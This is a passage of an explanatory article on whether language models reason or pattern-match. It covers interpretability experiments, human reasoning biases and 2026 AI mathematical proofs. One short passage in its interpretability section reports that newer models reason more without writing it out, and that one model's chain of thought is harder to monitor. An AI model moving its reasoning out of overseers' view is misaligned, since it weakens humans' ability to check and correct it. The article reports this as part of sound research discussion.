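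For a user, the important difference between such a method and the standard algorithm is that carrying works for numbers of any length. A method that needs an estimate within five of the true sum works well for two-digit numbers but would need a far more precise estimate for thirty-digit ones. This may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at long additions rose and fell erratically until Raju and Netrapalli told it to add digit by digit. However, nobody has traced that model's internals, so the connection is a guess.

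### Fillers and roles

A model also has to track how things are arranged. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words, so a network that represented a sentence by adding up one list of numbers for each word would get the same total for both.

R. Thomas McCoy, whose cipher tests had shown how much GPT-4's accuracy depended on probability, has studied how networks solve this problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from an idea that one of them, Paul Smolensky, introduced in 1987. It divides a structure into fillers, which are its parts, and roles, which are the positions those parts occupy. In "dogs chase cats", the filler "dogs" has the role of subject and "cats" has the role of object. The idea gives a formula for the activations that represent the whole structure:

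activations = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here each *f* is a list of numbers representing a filler, and each *r* is a list representing its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second. Suppose "dogs" is (2, 1), "cats" is (3, 5), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Then "dogs" as subject gives (2, 0, 1, 0), "cats" as object gives (0, 3, 0, 5), and their sum is (2, 3, 1, 5). The next table leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences.

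| Sentence | Adding the words alone | Adding each word combined with its role |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs chase cats | (5, 6) | (2, 3, 1, 5) |
| Cats chase dogs | (5, 6) | (3, 2, 5, 1) |

*W* is a fixed table of weights that mixes these numbers into a list as long as the network's list of activations, and *b* is a fixed list added to every result. Because of the mixing, no single activation stands for "subject" or "dogs". Someone who looked at the activations one by one would see no structure, even if the activations followed the formula exactly.

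Nobody builds this formula into a language model, but McCoy and colleagues used a method called DISCOVER to test whether networks learn to follow it. They first decide which fillers and roles to look for. A program then adjusts the lists, *W* and *b* until the formula's results are as close as possible to the network's activations. Finally, they replace the network's activations with the formula's results and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

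The first tests used ten small networks trained to reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, every network still reversed at least 99.98% of new lists correctly with the formula's numbers in place of its own. When all the letters had the same role, the networks did poorly. Roles based on a letter's neighbors also did worse than positions counted from both ends, even though they gave the formula 729 roles instead of 21, so the formula's success doesn't seem to come just from having many adjustable numbers.

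### Moving "clever" to another noun

McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to seven open-weight language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They looked at the activations for the period at the end of a sentence or list, where a model might store a summary of what came before. The formula reproduced the information in these activations well. But the researchers had trained a separate network to turn the activations back into words, so this test, like a probe, shows that the information is present but not that the language model uses it.

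They dealt with this in GPT-OSS-20b by replacing its activations with the formula's numbers, so the model had to answer from those. They did this at every layer and for every token of a problem, except fixed text such as the instructions. The six tasks were short arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of a few lines of code, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. On every task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's usual accuracy.

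The formula also makes it possible to edit one part of what the model has read. Take the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". To move "clever" to the lawyer, one subtracts the numbers for "clever" as a description of the subject and adds those for "clever" as a description of the object:

new activations = old activations − ("clever" with the subject) + ("clever" with the object)

A network edited like this behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", so when asked for the passive, it should write "the clever lawyer was helped by the doctor". When the researchers moved adjectives between nouns in GPT-OSS and asked it to change the tense, the edit worked 98% of the time. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should likewise change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was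 90.3%.

A network might still have stored "clever doctor" and "clever lawyer" as unrelated items, with no general way of combining a word with a position. To check, McCoy and colleagues refitted the formula without certain pairings, then tested it on sentences that contained them. For example, they might leave "scientist" as the subject out of the fitting data but keep "scientist" in other positions. If the network stored each pairing separately, the formula could only assign the leftover words to the leftover positions at random. With three missing pairings there are six possible orders, so it would be right about 17% of the time.

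The formula did much better than this for nearly all the networks and tasks, so most of the networks seem to combine words and positions systematically. The main exception in GPT-OSS was arithmetic, possibly because the model handles sums with specialized rules of thumb, although noise could also be the reason.

### Structure without reliability

These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim that language models only retrieve text, because a system that stored whole sentences would have no separate part for "clever" to subtract from one noun and add to another. The results also count against the older view that a network cannot represent structure unless someone builds it in.

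The results are much weaker evidence about whether a model will use the structure correctly. GPT-OSS got about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong with its own activations, so a model can represent two premises in an orderly way and still draw the wrong conclusion. DISCOVER describes how a network stores a problem, but not how it arrives at that representation or what later layers do with it.

The structure is also only approximate. McCoy and colleagues' separate network recovered 71% of complex sentences word for word from GPT-OSS's middle-layer activations, and 96% when given the formula's version of those activations. They interpret this to mean that the model represents the right structure imprecisely and that the formula removes the noise. Such noise might also cause a model to make mistakes on a long problem even when it has learned the method, though the experiment did not test this.

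Earlier experiments found that networks often failed when a familiar word appeared in an unfamiliar position, such as when "hedgehog" had always been a subject in training but was now an object. One would not expect this from a system that combines words and positions freely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop an orderly representation only for combinations that appeared in its training data. DISCOVER cannot rule this out, because the researchers withheld pairings only from the formula, not from the language model.

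Finally, the tests used short problems with a known structure, and the researchers had to supply the roles. Even so, the analysis of GPT-OSS took more than 3,000 hours on powerful processors. Finding the fillers and roles in an ordinary legal contract, where nobody knows in advance what they are, would take much more work.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The results appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

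*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks. The equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. Probing, feature-finding methods, and even some causal methods have produced plausible explanations of such networks.

The remedy it tests is to run the same analysis on many random networks and count how many do as well as the trained one:

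p = (1 + random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + all random networks)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If none does, *p* is about 0.01.

The first test trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, Google's language model from 2018. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the same network. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks. This does not mean that BERT's activations lack the information. Even a random network produces different numbers for "superb" and "dreadful", so a probe can learn the difference by itself. The high score on film reviews therefore shows that the words were in the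 input, not that BERT had identified the sentiment.

Another test examined evidence that language models contain a map of the world. Probes can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations. In Pythia-160m, a small open-weight model, they could explain about 45% of the variation in location from the word embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. By the final layers, the trained network did clearly better than versions with random layers, so the trained layers added some information about location. But a researcher who compared the network only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much they added.

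Causal methods avoid the simplest version of this problem, but they can also support several incompatible explanations at once. For example, a network might copy its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and output 1 if either of them is 1. One researcher removes B, sees that the network still works, and concludes that A produces the output. Another removes A and concludes that B produces it. Both explanations fit the network's ordinary behavior and are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity doesn't help choose between them. To see that either unit can change the output by itself, a researcher has to set A to 1 when the input is 0, then repeat the test with B alone.

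The interventions to try are obvious in this toy network, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which backup paths exist or when they operate. A real example of such a duplicate path is the direct link from Dallas to Austin, which exists alongside the two-step route through Texas.

The critique weakens some of the earlier findings more than others. A random network would not predict 1995 for a journal volume, let alone change its answer to 1998 after a particular edit, so the addition result is not the kind of false positive the critique describes. It could still be incomplete. The same goes for DISCOVER, whose success does not show which of several related formulas a network follows. If a study's main evidence is that a probe can read some concept from a model, it deserves little weight unless it also reports how well the probe does on a random network.

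*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits their evidence, and how uncertain each one is, instead of picking one. Some of the random comparisons require no retraining and little extra computing.

### Can internals predict a failure?

Users need to know whether a model will fail on the next problem more than they need to know how it added two numbers. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) proposed a competition to test whether examining a model's internals can help predict such failures. AIMO stands for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for models that solve very hard school mathematics problems.

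An entrant's program receives a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers. The program has to predict whether the model will still solve the altered versions. The organizers know the answer because they have run the model on those versions, and they count the model as not robust if it fails on most of them. They leave out unclear cases, such as a model that solves the original problem only some of the time.

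Mathematicians turned the problems into templates to make altered versions. One template asks for a length in a triangle and leaves its three side lengths blank. A short program calculates the correct answer for any suitable numbers. The plan was for 180 problems, half of them never published, with 30 reserved for the final test. Running at least eight models on those 30 gives about 240 test cases.

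The organizers tried two simple methods on one open-weight model with eight billion parameters. A probe on the activations predicted robustness correctly 58% of the time, and a method based on the model's confidence while it wrote its chain of thought reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The results varied by 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe was barely distinguishable from guessing. These were starting points for entrants to beat, but they show that the field was far from a dependable warning signal in mid-2026. The better method measured only how sure the model was, which requires no understanding of how it reasons.

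The final test is fairly small for its purpose. If the 240 cases were independent, an entry with a true accuracy of 69% would usually score within about six points of that. But the cases come from only 30 problems, and a problem that is hard for one model may well be hard for the others, so the real uncertainty is larger.

One could run the model on altered versions of these problems, as the organizers did to get their labels, without inspecting its internals. Inspection would be more valuable where nobody can generate altered versions with known answers, such as for a question about how a court would read a contract. A method that succeeded in the competition would still need to be tested on such questions.

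### The state of the field in late 2026

Limited access to models restricts all of this work. Outsiders cannot record the activations of the leading commercial models, so they cannot repeat Anthropic's study of Claude or apply DISCOVER to those models. The largest model McCoy and colleagues examined has 27 billion parameters, because they needed models that fit on a single processor. The findings may extend to models many times that size, but outside researchers cannot check whether they do.

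The companies that do have access have lowered their ambitions for complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team described a similar change the following year in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had long been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but over the previous year it had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

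Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, inspecting activations becomes more important, even if it reveals only part of what a model is doing.

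Some newer tools aim for that kind of partial view. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It estimates how small changes in the activations at one layer would affect what comes later, and averages this over many positions in a text. In work they present as preliminary, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe an improved version that drops groups of activations that give poor readings. In their tests, this version more reliably found the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, such as "Texas" in the question about Dallas.

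Some researchers are more hopeful about fully understanding networks. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire published a blog post arguing that neural networks may be easier to understand than most people think. Other researchers responded with praise and skepticism. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

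## Do people reason in a different way?

Many of the tests described so far assume that a system that reasons will ignore irrelevant details. When changing such a detail changes a model's answer, researchers count this as a sign of pattern matching. Psychologists have given people similar tests since the 1960s, and people don't reliably ignore these details either.

Psychologists call this a content effect. "Content" means the subject matter of a problem, such as beer or playing cards, not its logical form. A purely abstract reasoner would do equally well on any two problems with the same form.

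### Cards, syllogisms and even numbers

Peter Wason devised the best-known of these tests. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter on its back. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, only five of Wason's first 128 students got an equivalent problem right. Nearly half chose the two cards the rule mentions.

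People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". They see that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments and compared how often people made each of four standard selections.

| Selection | Abstract rules (104 experiments) | Everyday rules (44) | Rules about what people may do (80) |
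|---|---|---|---|
| D | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

The percentages leave out everyone who chose something other than these four selections, so they overstate how often people succeed. In one experiment with 351 people, only 20 chose the correct pair, and 138 chose something else.

The drinking rule also changes the task from finding out whether a rule is true, as in Wason's version, to looking for someone who may be breaking it. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993) describe an earlier experiment in which people did better even with an abstract rule about what one must do before taking "action A", so familiarity with bars isn't the whole explanation. People seem to have a fairly general method for reasoning about permissions that they don't apply to every sentence containing "if".

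Prior beliefs affect how people judge arguments. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta et al., 2024) gives the example of arguing that every student reads and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. People often call this argument valid. They are much less likely to accept it if "write essays" becomes "are professors", so that the conclusion is that some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students.

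This tendency is called belief bias, and it can be large. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, people judged syllogisms correctly 99% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 55% of the time when they conflicted. Logic can also interfere with judgments of believability. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes experiments in which people had to judge quickly whether a conclusion was believable. They were slower and made more mistakes when its validity conflicted with its believability, so they were registering the logical form even though they hadn't been asked about it.

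People make similar mistakes with concepts that have an exact definition. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), the psychologist Gary Lupyan found that some educated adults classified 798 as odd, including when they had no time pressure and could state the rule for even numbers. A sizeable minority thought that 400 was more even than 798. In another of his experiments, people imagined a contest open only to grandmothers, with an equal chance for each entrant. They tended to think that a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one, according to UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013).

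### The same effects in language models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new logic problems and gave them to people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. On syllogisms, the people and all the models were more accurate when the logical answer was also believable. On the card task, people and most of the models did significantly better with realistic rules. People and models mostly got easy questions right, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, and the content of these questions made little difference.

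The likeness was only partial. Large models generally did better than people on the card task, and they made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards the rule mentions, while models more often chose a card like the F, to which the rule doesn't apply. In the riddle experiment, people erred by missing tricks, while models erred by finding tricks that weren't there.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared effects. Models may have copied people's mistakes from the training text. Alternatively, people and models may both have adapted to a world in which believable conclusions are usually true, so relying on belief normally helps. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

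### The stew on the table

Logic puzzles are unusual problems, so doing badly on them may be weak evidence about ordinary thinking. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, instead used 433 short questions about everyday situations. For example, if Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, is Chicago now north or south of Ali? It is still north.

The study analyzed the answers of 142 people, who had each answered 55 questions, and tested 46 models. People were right 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Each question had two options, so someone who knew 42% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to get 71%.

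People and models tended to find the same questions difficult. Both did better with compass directions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a painting in the room, although turning around changes the compass direction of neither. Distant landmarks were also easier when the question used "in front of" or "behind". People and models also tended to expect effects that wouldn't happen. If a glass of wine is on the table and Ali bumps the lamp, the wine should stay in the glass, but people often failed to notice that Ali had bumped something else.

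Studdiford and Lupyan then changed a single word at a time. In one question, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people had to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. 79% correctly answered "colder", but fewer than 1% did when "coffee" was replaced with "stew". Google's Gemma-4-12B, the model they studied most closely, was even more sensitive to such substitutions than people. Its answers to these questions correlated only moderately with people's (0.40).

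Inattention can't explain the stew result, because people who weren't paying attention would have been right about half the time. A second group answered a set of questions and, later in the same session, retook ones they had got wrong. A wrong first answer multiplied the odds of a wrong second answer by 3.84. The researchers also looked for signs that some participants were chatbots and found none.

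Some of these answers may not be errors in reasoning. Someone who turns on a stove when there is stew on the table is probably about to heat the stew, and a reader naturally fills in that step. The instruction to give the "most likely" word encouraged this, and pretraining also teaches a model to predict the most likely word. The comparison may therefore have made people look more like language models than they would if asked what strictly follows. This objection is weaker for the painting, since no likely continuation of the story would move it to the other side of Ali.

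### Where the likeness comes from

To find out what made the models resemble people, Studdiford and Lupyan examined their attention heads. For each question, they wrote versions that changed the correct answer, for instance by replacing "north" with "south", and versions that changed only the subject matter, such as a mountain instead of a painting. They then ran the original question, but with one head's activations taken from an altered version, and measured the effect on the model's preference for the correct answer:

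preference = score of the correct option − score of the wrong option

effect of a head = preference before the replacement − preference after it

Suppose a model prefers the correct answer by 3.0. If a head's activations from the "south" version lower this to 2.8, and those from the "mountain" version lower it to 1.5, the effects are 0.2 and 1.5, so the head is mainly sensitive to content. A head with the opposite pattern is mainly sensitive to the abstract relation.

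The models had some attention heads that were sensitive to content and others that were sensitive to abstract relations. When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the heads most sensitive to content in Gemma-4-12B, its answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to abstract relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same was true on average across the 15 models they analyzed this way. They conclude that pattern matching makes the models' answers resemble people's, and that people probably rely heavily on it too.

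The conclusion about models is better supported than the one about people, because only the models were tested by switching parts off. Even for models, the result could reflect general damage, since the content-sensitive heads carry information about which object a question concerns, and a model can't answer without it. Switching off these heads lowered the models' accuracy more than switching off the others, which fits this explanation.

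The most accurate models resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these models have learned to form abstractions suited to the task while still using pattern matching, but they could not inspect the models' internals and have no direct evidence for this. If models keep improving on such questions, the resemblance to people may prove to be limited to weaker models.

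### What an error can show

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. An adult who calls 798 odd may still be able to tell odd numbers from even ones. People accept this about each other, but critics of language models often treat a wrong answer as proof that a model lacks an ability.

A wrong answer is strong evidence against an ability only if a system with that ability would seldom give it. In an invented example, people who understand the card task solve it 70% of the time, and people who don't understand it solve it 5% of the time. If someone is equally likely to be in either group, a wrong answer lowers the probability that she understands the task from 50% to 24%. If she then solves a new version, and the two results are independent, the probability rises to 82%. A success that is hard to achieve by luck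 can therefore outweigh an earlier failure.

The distinction can also become an excuse, because if every failure counts as a slip, no result could show that an ability is missing. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that slips should be sporadic, whereas the errors in their study were consistent and predictable. They are right that such errors show how people usually answer these questions. But people can habitually make errors they are able to avoid, and Studdiford and Lupyan accept that someone who gets the painting question wrong can step back and see the mistake.

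Researchers can test whether people or models are unable to do a task by improving the conditions, for instance by allowing more time or explaining the rule, and then trying new problems. Lampinen and colleagues found that the slowest 15% of people did better than chance on the card task with realistic rules, although the group as a whole did not. Strong models were more accurate with arbitrary and nonsense rules when they could write out their steps. In both cases, the people or models could do better than their first answers suggested.

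The same standard should apply to claims of potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. Some people can define an even number correctly and still misapply the definition. Such errors would still count against a model if they were much more frequent than people's or persisted under better conditions.

### Why similar scores don't mean equal trust

The fact that people make similar mistakes is not a reason to trust a model. Even if a person and a model are wrong equally often, their errors can differ in how predictable they are and how far they spread.

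Long experience helps people predict each other's mistakes. An employer expects more errors from someone who is tired or new to the job. A person who multiplies six-digit numbers correctly can almost certainly count the people in a photograph, but it is unsafe to assume the same of a machine. According to *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, the human mind can be a very misleading model for AI, because people judge how complex a task is by how hard they find it.

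*Computational Psychiatry for Computers* points out that computers can also make errors faster and on a larger scale. Suppose a thousand firms each employ a bookkeeper who has a 2% chance of misunderstanding a new tax rule. If the bookkeepers' mistakes are independent, about 20 firms will get the rule wrong. If all the firms use the same model instead, there might be a 2% chance that all thousand get it wrong in the same way. The average error rate is the same, but in the second case no firm can discover the mistake by comparing its accounts with another's.

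A different model may not catch the mistake either. Studdiford and Lupyan found that even errors that seemed idiosyncratic recurred across many models. A human reviewer is most useful where people and models make different mistakes, and would probably have approved the answer about the stew. The similarity between people and models therefore makes some errors easier to understand but harder to catch.

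### A matter of degree

If reasoning required ignoring subject matter completely, most people would not be reasoning most of the time. Lampinen and colleagues suggest treating abstract reasoning as a graded capacity that people and models have to different extents on different tasks. Researchers can then measure how much an answer depends on details that should affect it and how much on details that should not. A pocket calculator would do very well on this measure for addition, but it can't answer questions about everyday subjects.

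Pattern matching also covers more than recognizing a familiar sentence. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the meaningful words in sentences with nonsense and asked language models to recover the meaning. A model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Nothing in the sentence indicated a chair, but the model recovered the grammar and found a plausible event to fit it. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas regard pattern matching as an ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it.

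The difference between reasoning and pattern matching still matters when the usual pattern leads to the wrong answer. Someone who expects the stew to get warmer will usually be right in a real kitchen. But a tax adviser who applies the usual rule to an unusual contract may be badly wrong, and a client has the same reason to worry whether the adviser is a person or a model. The client needs to know how often the adviser notices that a case is unusual, which can't be learned from a good score on ordinary contracts or a list of human biases.

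## Do AI's mathematical discoveries settle the question?

In most of the tests described so far, someone knew the right answer, so it could have been in the model's training data. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem. In 2026, AI systems solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

| Date (2026) | Question | Answer | System | Proof checker used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Is Erdős's unit distance conjecture true? | No | OpenAI model | Later, by outsiders |
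| September | Can the Navier-Stokes equations for moving fluids break down? | Yes | OpenAI model | Yes |
| October and November | What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | 9/4 | OpenAI model | Yes |
| November | Is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers true? | Yes | A start-up's system, running an Anthropic model | Yes |
| November | Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Claude, guided by a mathematician | Yes |
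| December | Does every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space map some nontrivial closed subspace into itself? | No | Claude | Yes |

Lean, the proof checker most mathematicians use, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI fully formalized its Navier-Stokes results in Lean. Scott Aaronson wrote in November that Lean had certified the proof of the conjecture he made with Andris Ambainis, and that human experts had gone through and understood the proof. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that the December result is a five-page counterexample.

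### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Treating a longer distance in the grid as the unit can give more. If the points have whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge is at distance √65 from 16 others, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances one unit, so there are about 8*n* pairs.

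Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but they are larger and require a bigger grid. The gain therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

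The proof starts from the idea behind Erdős's grid. Sums of two squares are closely connected to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. Points in the plane can be treated as complex numbers, and two points are one unit apart when their difference has magnitude one. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that contain many more differences of magnitude one. To prove that suitable systems exist, it used class field towers and Golod-Shafarevich theory, which number theorists knew well but had not expected to matter for this problem.

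A computer search through small arrangements would have been very unlikely to find this. Even for 10¹⁰⁰ points, *n*^0.014 is only about 25.

According to Computational Complexity, one person at OpenAI ran the model and two others checked the proof. Nine outside mathematicians then simplified it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). They say that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with help from Codex, another OpenAI model. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later turned the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean, taking two older theorems as given.

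"One shot" describes only the successful run. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and didn't report in its announcement how many the model failed to solve. But the success was probably not a fluke, because another system came close to repeating it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access and arrived at the same central approach.

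### Multiplying large tables of numbers

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be split into blocks, and those blocks into smaller blocks. Using his method at every level reduces the work to about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can approach. Before OpenAI's results, researchers had proved that the exponent is at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2.

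OpenAI's model proved in October that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Its proof showed that faster methods exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) generalized the model's central trick and used it to build an explicit algorithm.

The trick saves multiplications of polynomials, which are sums of powers of a variable *z*. Suppose one needs the products of a polynomial *A* with *c* + 1 others, called P₁, P₂ and so on. One multiplies *A* only by the *c* differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, then shifts the results and adds them:

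A(P₁ − zP₂) + zA(P₂ − zP₃) + … = AP₁ − z^c × AP_(c+1)

Everything in the middle cancels. If *c* is large enough, the two remaining products occupy different powers of *z*, so one can read off AP₁ and then work out the others from the differences. This alone saves nothing, because the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials. But the useful part of one more product fits into the gap of unused powers between the two remaining products, so *c* multiplications give *c* + 2 results.

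Pass repeats this in many variables and converts the saving into a method for matrices, whose exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With *c* = 10 this is 2.367, just below the old record. With *c* = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as *c* grows. The method would be useless in practice, because it saves time only for impossibly large matrices.

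In November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof works by contradiction. A faster algorithm could be used to compress certain networks, which test whether all the words in a list are different, below the minimum size the proof establishes for them. OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, and the auditing site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through two separate checkers.

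Here, humans mostly verified and explained the model's work. This was still important, because the model's unchecked work can be wrong. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts from the same collection after someone found a sign error. OpenAI had not formalized any of the three.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good estimate of how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the true count can differ from this estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

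People contributed more to this proof than to the other two. Alpöge says he found two ideas in a simpler setting and steered Claude toward a setting where they might work together. Claude then "far outpaced" him, supplying technical machinery from areas in which he says he has little mastery. He thought its suggestion about the length of a chain of constructions would astonish other mathematicians.

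Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, because he had not yet mastered the argument himself. The code runs to about 17 million lines, and two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). We therefore know that the hypothesis is true, although nobody fully understood why when the proof was announced. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that in October human experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement.

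If a company tries a model on thousands of open questions and announces the successes, the solved ones may be those that happened to suit the model. The Riemann hypothesis is also less exposed to this selection problem, because people had named it in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, credits this point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Few expected the hypothesis to be solved soon. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that only days earlier the central forecast on the prediction site Metaculus had been 2035.

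### What a new proof rules out

Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models cannot have copied them. Luck doesn't explain them either, because one wrong step can ruin a proof, and text that only sounded like mathematics would almost never pass Lean's checks. The simplest form of the parrot charge, that a language model can only repeat what it has read with small changes, is therefore false. The proofs don't refute Bender and Koller's octopus argument, because a formal proof needs no words for things outside the text.

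A model could still have found the individual steps of a new proof in its training text. In August, OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model, and mathematicians soon recognized some of the ideas. One result was a group (a type of algebraic structure) that lacks a property called soficity. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Another result, on how tightly balls can fit together in very high-dimensional spaces, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator.

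The unit distance proof also relied on known tools. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians who simplified the proof, said he was less surprised after seeing the construction, The Decoder reports. Another of the nine, the number theorist Arul Shankar, thought current models can have "original ingenious ideas". These judgments are compatible because applying an old tool where nobody thought to use it can be very original.

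### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati thinks models could do all this without much reasoning, through what he calls approximate retrieval. He told Quanta Magazine that it lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He thinks a model needs to absorb enough examples of what steps look like to imitate them and combine them into a plausible result, which can then be verified, rather than learn a general reasoning process. He still said of the unit distance proof that "we are in wondrous times".

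This hypothesis can explain how models prove new theorems. Published mathematics contains an enormous number of steps, and few proofs need a step unlike any that came before. A model that recalls which steps tend to follow which, adapts them to the problem and discards combinations that fail will sometimes prove a new theorem. Reinforcement learning then makes the combinations that worked more likely. The hypothesis also explains why models have improved most in verifiable domains such as mathematics and programming.

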